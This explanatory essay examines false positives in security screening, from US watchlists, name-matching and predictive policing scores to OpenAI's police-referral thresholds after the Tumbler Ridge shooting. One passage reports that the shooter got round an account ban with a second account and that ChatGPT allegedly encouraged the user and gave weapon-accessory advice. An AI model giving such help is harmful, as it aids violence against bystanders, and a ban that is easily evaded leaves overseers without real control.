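Ibrahim sued in January 2006. The government argued repeatedly that she had no right to bring the case, and she needed two appeals to establish that she did. In May 2013 the government told her lawyers that her listing had been inadvertent, without saying how it happened. They learned how in September, when they questioned Kelley, the agent responsible, under oath. He had not known about his mistake either. Officials had corrected the No Fly entry in 2005, but apparently no one had told him.

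At the trial that December, government lawyers conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat and never had been. Alsup ruled for her in January 2014. She had already received cash settlements from the local and private defendants. His order required the federal government to correct its records and give her information, but it awarded no damages.

The argument over lawyers' fees lasted almost seven more years. Courthouse News reported that her lawyers, who had worked without pay, asked for more than $3.9 million. Alsup called the request "grossly broad". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he awarded about $455,000 including expenses, but the appeals court threw out the award in 2019 because he had cut the fees on the wrong legal basis. *Lawyers who challenged “no-fly” order finally get paid* (2020), published by the advocacy site Papers, Please!, reports that the case closed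 in December 2020 after a settlement of undisclosed size. It argues that the government fought so hard to deter other travellers from suing. No court found that this was the motive. Still, it took nearly eight years to expose one wrongly completed form, and a traveller without free lawyers could hardly have kept going that long.

### Maher Arar and a description that crossed a border

An agency can search its own databases for an incorrect entry, but it has much less control over information it has already shared with another country.

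The Royal Canadian Mounted Police first took notice of Maher Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian engineer, in 2001 after he met a man it was investigating. The force asked American customs officials to watch for Arar and his wife, describing them as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. It also gave American investigators its case files without the usual written limits on their use. On 26 September 2002, American officials detained Arar as he changed planes in New York on his way home. They sent him to Syria by way of Jordan, and Syrian officials tortured him and held him for about a year.

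A Canadian public inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor reported in 2006 that the police had no basis for calling Maher Arar and his wife extremists. The police also got some details wrong, such as placing Arar near Washington on 11 September 2001, when he was in San Diego. O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed an offence or threatened Canada's security. He thought the Americans had very likely relied on the Canadian information, but the inquiry could not establish this for certain because the American government did not take part.

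In January 2007 Canada apologised to Arar and paid him C$10.5 million plus legal costs. The United States kept him on its watchlist, saying it had its own information. Canada's public safety minister, who had seen the American file, said it contained nothing new to justify keeping him on the list.

The Canadian police had considered Arar a person of interest, which can mean only that investigators want to know who someone is, but the label they sent abroad was much stronger. An American officer reading it had no way to know how little evidence supported it, and a passport check would only have confirmed that Arar was the man it described.

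### How many records were wrong

Ibrahim and Arar are two famous cases among hundreds of thousands of listings, so they do not show how common errors are. The best public figures come from old audits by the US Justice Department's inspector general. In 2007 the auditors examined 105 watchlist records that the Center had already checked for quality and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. They also reported that 45% of the records the Center reviewed after travellers complained needed correction or removal. That figure cannot be applied to the whole list, because people who complain are more likely than others to have a bad record.

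A misspelt name or missing birth date can make the record of a real terrorist useless, so bad records cause misses as well as false positives. The 38% figure therefore doesn't mean that two in five listed people were harmless.

The inspector general's 2009 audit of FBI watchlist nominations found both missing and outdated records. The FBI had failed to nominate people it should have in 15% of the terrorism investigations sampled. Among the closed cases sampled, it never removed the subjects in 8% and removed them late in 72%. The auditors linked 35% of the nearly 69,000 identities the FBI had nominated to case files with an outdated terrorism classification or no terrorism classification.

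These figures are more than fifteen years old. A 2014 follow-up found that the FBI had improved but was still slow to add and remove names. No later public audit appears to give an overall error rate that can be compared with the 2007 rate.

### Easier listing after December 2009

Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's attempt to bomb a flight to the United States on 25 December 2009 showed the danger of leaving someone off a watchlist. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before. Officials entered him in TIDE but judged the evidence too weak for the central watchlist. A White House review found that the government had enough information to have potentially stopped him, but that its analysts had not connected it. The State Department also thought at first that he had no valid American visa, because of a misspelling of his name.

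Officials responded partly by requiring less evidence. By the end of 2010, one tip from a source they judged credible could be enough to list someone. They also widened the No Fly criteria, which had covered threats to aircraft, to include people who might attack other targets.

The No Fly List grew quickly. In October 2008 the homeland security secretary said it had 2,500 names. It had about 10,000 in 2011, 21,000 in 2012, and more than 47,000 according to a leak in August 2013. In 2016 Senator Dianne Feinstein said it had 81,000, more than thirty times the 2008 total. The new criteria were probably only one reason for the growth, since wars in Syria and elsewhere also produced new suspects. The total does not measure how many of the people listed were dangerous.

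Lowering the standard could have helped list a man like Abdulmutallab, whose father's warning was a single credible source. But it did nothing about analysts who failed to combine reports or clerks who misspelt names. It also gave more weight to one informant's word, which makes it harder to filter out reports motivated by a grudge or based on a lie.

### When two people have the same name

Even a perfect list causes false positives if the matching is crude. In 2005 about 30,000 people complained that the airlines' software had matched them to listed names. A year later the television programme *60 Minutes* brought together 12 men named Robert Johnson, all of whom had been pulled aside at airports. The intended target was probably a man convicted of plotting to bomb a cinema and a Hindu temple in Toronto. Secure Flight reduced the problem by collecting full names, dates of birth and gender.

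TransUnion, one of the largest American credit-reporting companies, charged car dealers and other businesses an extra fee to check their customers against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom Americans may not do business. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the software compared only a customer's first and last names with those on the list. If both matched, TransUnion put an alert on the credit report calling the customer a "potential match".

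In 2011, staff at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, told Sergio Ramirez that he could not buy a car on credit because he was on the government's "terrorist list". He sued the credit agency TransUnion on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and a jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. The Supreme Court overturned the award, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as terrorists by credit agency* (2021). The court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses had suffered a concrete harm and could sue for the false alerts.

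The Court's distinction resembles the one between a wasted alert and a wrongful action. The false labels on the other 6,332 people had stayed inside the company. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that receiving a letter that links you to terrorists is obviously harmful in itself. A practical objection is that an alert in a credit file can reach a dealer the next time the person applies for a loan, so the person remains exposed until someone removes it.

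TransUnion could have avoided many of the alerts by also comparing birth dates. But a lender that does business with a listed person risks a heavy penalty, while most of the harm from a false match falls on the customer it wrongly turns away. Lenders therefore have a reason to tolerate loose matching, and the companies that sell them the software seem unlikely to tighten it unless courts or regulators make false alerts expensive.

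### The student records of 2025

In spring 2025 the US government checked almost every foreign student in the country against a police database and cancelled thousands of the students' records based on the results. The main evidence is the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), in which Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, a senior DHS official.

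Watson's staff took the names from SEVIS, the database that universities and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use to track foreign students. The staff ran the names in batches through the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which had also held the file behind Ibrahim's nomination. The center's database contains records of convicted criminals, but also of missing people and people whom the police arrested but never charged.

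| Stage | Number, from the court hearing |
|---|---|
| Student names searched | just under 1.3 million |
| Initial hits | over 16,000 |
| Names sent to the State Department after checks | just over 6,400 |
| Visas revoked | over 3,000 |
| False identity matches found later | 23 |

*Visa and immigration policy*, a guide by the American Institute of Physics, attributes the fall in hits from 16,000 to 6,400 to the removal of false matches. If false matches account for the whole drop, about 60% of the initial hits were for the wrong person. The later checks seem to have worked well, since 23 errors among 6,400 names is about 0.4%.

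Those 23 were only the cases of mistaken identity. Akshar Patel, the student who brought the lawsuit, was correctly matched to an entry in the police database, which came from a dismissed reckless-driving case in Texas. He had disclosed that case to the government at least twice. The government's lawyer agreed that Patel was in the country lawfully and had been when ICE terminated his record.

Watson said that his staff had reviewed each hit and sorted it by charge and outcome. The emails suggest that this made little difference. On 1 April Watson sent the State Department a spreadsheet of 735 students, including Patel. The reply came the next afternoon and divided them into two groups. For students with valid visas, the State Department asked in what order DHS wanted it to revoke them. It asked DHS to terminate the student records only of those without a valid visa. Fifteen minutes later,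 a DHS division chief ordered staff to terminate everyone's. (In an order that Reason quotes, a California judge attributed the fifteen minutes to the State Department, but the emails show that they came after its reply.)

The official who terminated Patel's record also had to choose a reason from a menu, and chose failure to maintain his immigration status, which was untrue. The government's lawyer could only guess that this was the one option with a space for details of the police record. As with Kelley's form, a badly designed screen may have led an official with a vague concern to record a false statement.

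Watson called a termination a "red flag" that should prompt a university to check whether a student was still complying with the visa rules. But in May, Judge Jeffrey White in California found overwhelming evidence that universities treated it as the loss of lawful status and that students lost permission to work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*. Reyes pointed out that DHS could have written to the universities and asked them to look into the names.

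Watson agreed that there were thousands of terminations, but the court evidence does not give an exact number. Campus Safety's *Trump Administration Restores Thousands of International Student Visas* (2025) reports that the government told congressional committees on 10 April that it had terminated more than 4,700 records. By late April, students had filed nearly a hundred lawsuits, according to Michigan Public (2025). On 25 April a government lawyer said in court that ICE would restore the terminated records, at least temporarily, while it wrote a policy. The hearing does not include a count of the restored records.

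ICE restored the students' records faster than Ibrahim obtained any relief, probably because thousands of students had the same complaint at once and dozens of judges were asking the same questions. In the New Jersey case *Doe v. Noem* (2025), ICE had restored all six plaintiffs' records by 28 April, but the students said harmful notations remained. White found that restoring records retroactively could not undo the disruption to students' education and jobs. According to *W.B. v. Noem*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he suspended parts of his order in August, but the rest still barred ICE from reversing the plaintiffs' restored records.

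The State Department, which controls visas separately, continued to revoke them. It reported revoking 8,000 student visas in 2025, most after the students had encounters with the police. AIP notes that the department has not disclosed whether it still bases new revocations on simple matches with the police database.

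## Scores that predict who will become dangerous

A watchlist entry starts with an official's suspicion of someone. A person-based risk score instead ranks everyone in a police database, so it can single out people whom no officer had suspected. The forecast can be wrong even when the records are accurate.

### How a risk score works

Analysts first choose an outcome to predict, such as an arrest for a shooting within the next 18 months. They gather old records of people whose outcomes they already know and choose input variables such as age and earlier arrests. A statistical model compares the people who had the outcome with those who did not and gives each variable a weight. Analysts then apply the weights to current records to get a score for each person. The agency ranks people by score, picks a threshold and decides what to do about those above it.

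The choice of outcome matters because an agency can only use outcomes it records, and records such as arrests depend on where police look as well as on who commits crimes. The threshold often depends on how many people officers have time to visit. Chicago's police wanted the top 20 people in each district, and the sheriff in Pasco County, Florida, wanted 100 in all. Round numbers like these don't come from the rule that weighs the harm of acting against the harm it prevents.

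### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago Police Department began scoring people in 2012 with models built by the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study from the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, provides the best evidence on the results. It evaluated the first version of the city's Strategic Subject List, which the department sent to its district commanders in March 2013.

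That version predicted who would be murdered. Its two inputs were counts of a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who was later murdered. Person A had a second-degree link if police had arrested A with B and B with C, and C was later murdered. The model counted links from the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. It fitted a quadratic curve, so each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For people with many links, the curve gave a risk thousands of times that of the general public. This was probably an artefact of the curve, and the scores stopped at "500+".

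Headquarters staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence, which left 426 people on it. Commanders received no specific instructions for dealing with them. In seven of the 22 districts, officers went looking for listed people, usually at home. In ten, they made contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and in the other five they did some of both. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and in more than two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. The researchers doubted that the department's use of the list counted as a prevention strategy.

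### What the pilot did to the people on the list

The department refused to run an experiment that would have put some high-scoring people on the list at random and left others off. Saunders and colleagues instead used as a comparison group high-scoring people who had not made the list, either because their district had many others or because headquarters had left them out.

The comparison group consisted of 17,754 unlisted people with at least one link to a homicide victim. Each person's weight was p / (1 − p), where p was the estimated probability that someone with their traits would be on the list. A person with a 50% chance of being listed had a weight of 1, and a person with a 1% chance had a weight of about 0.01. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273.

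Over the following year, listed people were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or murder. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the list probably didn't cause this. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the list had come out in each of the six preceding months, they found an even bigger fall every time.

The only clear difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and it was one of five outcomes the researchers tested. The published standard error implies a range of about 1.2 to 6.7 times. The researchers found no convincing signs that the list had provoked more shootings. The department suggested instead that officers looked for suspects on the list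 after a shooting. If so, police were treating people listed as likely victims as likely offenders. Some of the nine may well have been guilty, and the researchers thought the programme might have improved justice by identifying more perpetrators, but they had data only on arrests, not on convictions.

The pilot also shows that a score can be informative and still be wrong about most people. Three of the 426 people on the list (0.7%) were murdered that year, about 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. The city's other 402 murder victims were not on the list. Counting everyone on the list who was a victim of a shooting or was arrested for one raises the figure to 29 people, or 6.8%. The institute that built the model later said that 29% of the 400 top-ranked people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months.

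### Nearly 400,000 scores

Nobody outside the institute seems to have checked the 29% figure. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The police were already using the fifth version when RAND published its study of the first.

The fifth version predicted who would be a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. Its inputs were:

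- shootings in which the person was the victim
- assaults and batteries in which the person was the victim
- age at the latest arrest
- arrests for violence
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. Everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years got one, even if the offence was minor. People who had been shot but never arrested did not get one, because the department had no identification number for them.

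The inspector general called the scores unreliable. They did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect who was arrested or who stayed out of trouble in that time. A few records showed crimes after the person's date of death. An arrest counted the same whether it led to a conviction, an acquittal or no charge.

Officers misunderstood the scores too. About 16% of scored people were confirmed gang members, but one district commander estimated that about 95% were members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. Any sworn officer could look up a score. Outside agencies received scores through arrest reports, although senior police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. One programme used the scores to choose whom to visit with an offer of social services, and people who had been visited could face harsher charges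 at their next arrest.

The police ended the programme in November 2019. They had acted on the model for years without ever obtaining a copy from the institute.

### Home visits in Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County acted far more aggressively on a cruder score. *Targeted*, a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), reports that people got points for each arrest, even when prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date or appeared in at least five police reports, including as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, and analysts chose about 100 "prolific offenders" by hand.

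Deputies then visited them at home repeatedly. They made more than 12,500 checks on almost 1,000 people in five years, according to dispatch logs, and at least a tenth of those people were under 18. Rio Wojtecki was 15, and his only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles from carports with a friend. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, though he already had a probation officer. The office told the newspaper that he belonged to a gang, which he and his mother denied.

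Deputies also penalized relatives, fining one mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens and citing other families for missing house numbers. A former corporal said that when two teenagers would not come out of a house, his team arrested the father, Robert Jones, instead. Many visits were polite, and three of the parents interviewed did not mind them. But *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) quotes internal emails that the plaintiffs' lawyers later obtained, in which one deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

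The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in burglaries and thefts. McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby, but violent crime rose only in Pasco. The office replied that its neighbours used the same approach, so their results showed that it worked. In *Read the Pasco Sheriff’s Office response to our investigation*, the Tampa Bay Times reports that one of these agencies said it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them, but four others said they used no algorithm to pick people.

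Four residents sued, and the case ended in December 2024, just before trial. Their lawyers, at the Institute for Justice, announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) is more qualified. It acknowledges that checks at the four plaintiffs' homes, some of them at night, went beyond the implied permission anyone has to knock on a door, "directly and substantially interfered" with the plaintiffs' right to family relationships, and interfered with their liberty. But it also records that the sheriff denied liability and that the court had found the written policies constitutional on their face. The plaintiffs received $105,000 between them, and the sheriff promised not to bring back the programme or anything substantially similar.

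### Why a prevented crime looks like a false alarm

Dalanea Taylor, one of the four plaintiffs, was arrested 14 times before she turned 17. After prison, she stayed out of trouble, but deputies kept visiting her. She may have already changed, which would make her a false positive from the first visit, or, as the sheriff could argue, the visits may have kept her out of trouble. Her record would look the same in either case, which is the problem of selective labels.

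Suppose a score picks out 1,000 people, police visit all of them, and 50 of the 1,000 shoot someone within a year. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for this result.

| | Poor score, useless visits | Better score, useful visits | Good score, very effective visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would have shot someone if left alone | 50 | 100 | 500 |
| People whom the visits stopped | 0 | 50 | 450 |
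| People who shot someone anyway | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| People who were harmless all along | 950 | 900 | 500 |
| **What police see: people who shot no one** | **950** | **950** | **950** |

Police know only that 50 of the 1,000 people flagged committed a shooting and 950 did not. They cannot tell which of the 950 would have done so without the visits, so they cannot separate prevented shootings from false alarms. A sheriff can therefore present the 950 as crimes prevented, while a critic can use the same data to claim a 95% error rate.

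To apply the earlier rule for when to act, the agency needs to know p, the chance that a flagged person is a real threat, and e, the chance that acting prevents the harm. If it acts against everyone it flags, it observes only p × (1 − e), the share of flagged people who do harm anyway. That share is 5% in all three columns, although p ranges from 5% to 50% and e from 0% to 90%.

The error then gets into the next version of the score. If the third column is true, analysts who train a new model on that year's records will find that 950 out of 1,000 people with these traits did nothing, and the model will rate such people as fairly safe. If police then stop visiting them, shootings like the 450 that the visits prevented may start to happen.

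### How police contact raises the next score

Police visits can also raise a person's score, because police who watch someone closely record more about them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect mathematically for neighbourhoods.

In a thought experiment, an urn holds red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood it stands for and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Even if both neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, the patrols settle at a split that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws, rather than at half and half. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, the police eventually patrol almost nowhere else. They never discover the crime they are missing,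 because they record only what they find on patrol.

The remedy is to give less weight to crimes that police discover in places they were likely to patrol anyway. In the model, the police draw a second ball after finding a crime and add a new one only if the two colours differ. Residents' reports of crime also weaken the feedback loop but do not remove it.

Much the same could happen when police score people instead of neighbourhoods. In Pasco, deputies looked for reasons to make arrests during their visits, and every arrest added points to a person's score. Police arrested Robert Jones three times in a few months. Prosecutors dropped the charges from two of those arrests, but under the office's rules those arrests would still have added to his score.

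The evidence from Chicago is weaker. Saunders and colleagues found that listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have an officer write a contact card about them, but found no significant rise in arrests overall. The risk of a loop also depends on the model's inputs. The number of drug offences police record depends heavily on how hard they look, while they usually learn of a gunshot wound wherever it happens. The sixth and last version of Chicago's model dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation and kept shooting victimisation, which should have made it less prone to the loop.

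### What randomising would show

The most direct way to separate prevented crimes from false alarms is to randomly choose some flagged people to leave alone and visit the rest. If 10% of the people left alone shoot someone and 5% of those visited do, then about 10% of flagged people would shoot someone without a visit, and visits prevent about half of those shootings.

An agency can randomise only near the threshold, where it is least sure that acting is worthwhile, and still act on the people with the highest scores. If officers can visit only 100 of 200 people with almost the same score, choosing by lottery is arguably fairer than choosing by a one-point difference. But results from people near the threshold may not hold for those far above it.

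Such trials also need more people than most police forces have on their lists. Chicago's whole list had 426 people. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level), a trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to detect a halving of the list's 0.7% murder rate, and about 650 in each group to detect a halving of involvement in any shooting, which was more common.

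The ethical limits on randomised trials depend on what police do to the people they pick. Randomising an offer of job training or counselling is easy to defend when nobody knows whether it works. Few people would accept random detention, or a trial that left alone a man who had just bought a rifle and named his target. A police chief also has to consider that someone in the untreated group might kill a child, which may be part of why agencies refuse to run these trials.

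A less troubling method is to compare people just above a department's threshold with people just below it, if the department applies the threshold strictly. RAND considered this in Chicago, but too many people with the same scores had ended up on both sides of the threshold. Another such method is to compare the cases of strict and lenient officials when cases are assigned at random, since lenient officials leave alone some people whom strict ones would have acted against.

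### Why thresholds tend to fall after an attack

When a security system misses an attacker, the public learns the names of the attacker and the victims, and often the warning signs that officials ignored. A family that police visited for no good reason has little wish to publicize it. Reporters needed months to obtain Pasco's list, which by then had been in use for about five years. An official who sets a threshold therefore hears a great deal about misses and little about false positives, and will be inclined to lower the threshold. American officials lowered the threshold for the No Fly List after the attempted bombing of December 2009.

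A single missed killer is weak evidence that the old threshold was too high, because any threshold that lets some people through will sometimes let through a killer. The threshold may still have been too high, so lowering it may be right.

AI companies now face this choice, because people describe violent plans and fantasies to chatbots. In the best-documented case, from June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a ChatGPT account whose user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had been describing scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The company banned the account but did not call the police.

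The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* gives OpenAI's reason for not alerting them. OpenAI said it referred users to police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then committed suicide.

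The ban had not kept the shooter off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered a second account only after police released the shooter's name (Castanet, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as telling the user, "You can still be twisted," and "Just be clever about it." A media report alleges that in the months before the attack, ChatGPT also gave advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (summarised in Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

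### How OpenAI's rule changed

Later in February, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister that it would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes him as "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". A few days later OpenAI set out its policy in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

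OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" in its referral policy but loosened their meaning. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that a user no longer has to specify a target, a method and a time for a threat to qualify. Trained staff still review the automated flags. OpenAI has said it would refer Van Rootselaar's account if it came up today.

Before the change, OpenAI reported about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which also draws on the *Wall Street Journal*. Between July and September 2026 it made more than 200 referrals, a pace of over 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times the old number. Some of the increase may come from having more users or better detection, and the two figures may not count quite the same thing. Still, a rise this large soon after a looser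 rule looks like the drift we would expect from the asymmetry.

It is unknown how many of the 200 were false positives. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to or how many users it had screened. OpenAI does publish half-yearly counts in related areas. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. OpenAI has promised a first report on community safety in early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures on referrals.

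OpenAI said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as evidence. One was about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If he never attacks his son, it will still be unclear whether the referral prevented a killing or led police to jail a harmless man.

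### Should AI companies report more users?

According to Mint, OpenAI employees from several departments met in summer 2025, before the shooting, and went through about ten cases to settle what to report. The investigators wanted to report far more, while the legal team wanted to protect users' privacy. The company also noted that unannounced police visits are distressing for young people and their families.

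One case involved a Texas teenager who spent hours after school role-playing a massacre at the school with ChatGPT. The teenager uploaded a map of the school, selfies with a gun and photographs of cheerleaders as targets. Leaders decided not to tell the police. Employees know of no violence by the teenager since, though that doesn't show the decision was right.

The argument for reporting more is that the company may be the only one to see the warning, while the police may have other evidence that makes sense of it. Police had already been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have led them to investigate further, though the earlier visits had not prevented the attack, and nobody can know whether another would have. Missing such a case does enormous harm, much more than a short, careful visit by a trained officer.

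As the Pasco checks showed, visits are not always short and careful. A report can also stay in police databases for years, and a company in California has no control over what police in another country do with it. Many people write violent fiction, and many more say terrible things when they are angry or ill. If they expect the police to read what they type, some will stop confiding in a chatbot that might have pointed them towards help. They may also move to one that reports nobody.

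Which argument is stronger depends on the case. The Texas teenager had a gun, a plan of the building and chosen victims, and it is hard to see why a company should not report that. Violent writing with none of those details is much weaker evidence, and a rule that sends it to the police will mostly flag harmless people. It isn't possible to tell from OpenAI's published figure which kind of case makes up most of the 200.

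Under the old rule, OpenAI's staff considered and rejected an unknown number of referrals, and some of those users would meet the new rule. Nobody reported them, so their later behavior shows roughly what such people do when police do not step in. If OpenAI could find out how many of them later hurt someone, it could estimate p without withholding any new referrals. The estimate would be rough because the company often doesn't know who its users are and had already banned some of them.

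For now, nearly all the pressure is toward alerting the police. Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia also sued in September, alleging a failure to warn the police. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school and mental health services, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, published by the French site Developpez.com.

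In November a public inquiry into the murder of three girls in Southport, England, heard about more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers had used AI tools. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, was not surprised by the number because ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot. Nobody appears to have compiled a list of people whom a chatbot company wrongly reported.

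OpenAI has also lowered the threshold for milder actions. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* describes new limits on practical information about weapons for teenagers "even when there's no sign of violent intent". The limits will block many harmless questions, but a refused answer harms a teenager far less than a police visit.

Publicity about false positives can also create pressure to end a programme. Press coverage and a lawsuit helped to discredit the Pasco programme, and the sheriff's office phased it out. The public could learn the names of people it had wrongly flagged and see body-camera footage, which will seldom be possible with referrals from a chatbot company.

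### Drivers stopped for a suspicious route

Some people never learn that software flagged them. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over* summarises a report by ACLU policy analyst Jay Stanley, which the ACLU published on 26 October 2026, on American police who stop drivers because software flagged their travel as suspicious. Roadside cameras photograph number plates and record the place and time. Software combines the sightings into a history of each car's movements, looks for patterns it was trained to flag and alerts the police.

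Flagging a car for its movements differs from checking its plate against a list of stolen cars, because nobody has reported anything about the car. One woman on a cross-country road trip said an officer stopped her because a system had flagged her movements.

Stanley suggests that an officer who gets such an alert may look for a minor traffic violation to justify the stop. The US Supreme Court has allowed such stops since *Whren v. United States* in 1996, as long as the driver broke a traffic rule. In some documented cases, officers hid the real reason for the stop. The driver gets a warning about a lane change, and the file shows an ordinary traffic stop. The department can credit the software if the officer finds drugs, but it may have no record of the software's mistake if there was nothing to find.

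Stanley expects the systems to catch far more innocent people than wrongdoers. That is likely when wrongdoers are so rare, but the report relies on individual incidents, and no force seems to have published the share of these stops that found a crime. A force could start measuring that share by requiring officers to log the alert as the reason for the stop.

### The European Union's ban

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as someone's behaviour, movements or finances. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked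 to criminal activity.

A driver flagged by software only for an unusual route seems to be protected, as does someone scored on age and associates. But the word "solely" is open to dispute. Pasco's analysts picked the final 100 names by hand, and a European police force that worked the same way could argue that its decisions were not based solely on profiling. The better reading is probably that an analyst who reviews the same profile and adds no new facts has not changed the basis of the decision.

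The ban might not cover some of the systems described here at all. It applies to predictions about offenders, and the first Chicago model predicted murder victims, though officers seem to have used its list to find suspects. Pasco's points system may not have counted as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and governments do much of their terrorist screening as national security work.

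## How decision speed changes the cost of a mistake

Police can spend days checking a risk score before they knock on a door, but an air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire. Time matters because evidence keeps arriving after an alert. A pilot may answer the radio, or a customer may confirm a payment, showing that a suspicious target is harmless. If the target is a real attacker, though, waiting gives it more time to attack.

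### When to stop waiting

The earlier rule for acting weighed the harm of a wrongful action (H) against the loss from an attack (L), given the chance that the threat is real (p) and the chance that acting works (e). To account for time, let c be the chance that another minute of checking clears a harmless target, and let a be the amount e falls during that minute.

Acting now has an expected loss of (1 − p)H + p(1 − e)L. Waiting a minute, then acting unless the check has cleared the target, has an expected loss of (1 − p)(1 − c)H + p(1 − e + a)L. Waiting is better when

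(1 − p) × c × H > p × a × L

An operator should keep waiting as long as each extra minute prevents more wrongful harm, on average, than it adds in attack losses.

The rule applies only if p is high enough to justify acting. Below that threshold, the operator keeps watching without acting. The rule also assumes that checking never clears a real attacker, and it covers only the next minute. If useful evidence will take an hour to arrive, such as a reply from a foreign police force, the operator has to compare the benefit of waiting the whole hour with the risk.

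Suppose security software flags an employee's laptop, and there is a 20% chance that an intruder controls it. Disconnecting a harmless laptop costs $500 in lost work, while an intruder does $1,000 of damage a minute. An analyst reading the logs has a 10% chance each minute of clearing a harmless machine. On average, waiting another minute saves $40 (0.8 × 0.1 × $500) and costs $200 (0.2 × $1,000). The company should disconnect the laptop now and check afterwards, since it can reconnect the machine if the alert was false. If the flagged machine held a hospital's records and disconnecting it did $50,000 of harm, waiting a minute would save $4,000 on average, so the analyst should check first.

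Suppose a warship's crew thinks an approaching aircraft is 70% likely to be an attacker. Shooting down an airliner would kill its 300 passengers, and failing to stop an attack would kill 300 sailors. If the crew has a 20% chance each minute of clearing a harmless aircraft, waiting a minute saves 0.3 × 0.2 × 300, or 18 lives on average. While the aircraft is far away, a minute's delay might reduce the chance of stopping an attack by one percentage point, which loses an average of 2.1 lives. In the last minute that chance might fall by 90 points, losing at least 189. The crew should wait until the last minute begins, then fire only if nothing has cleared the aircraft.

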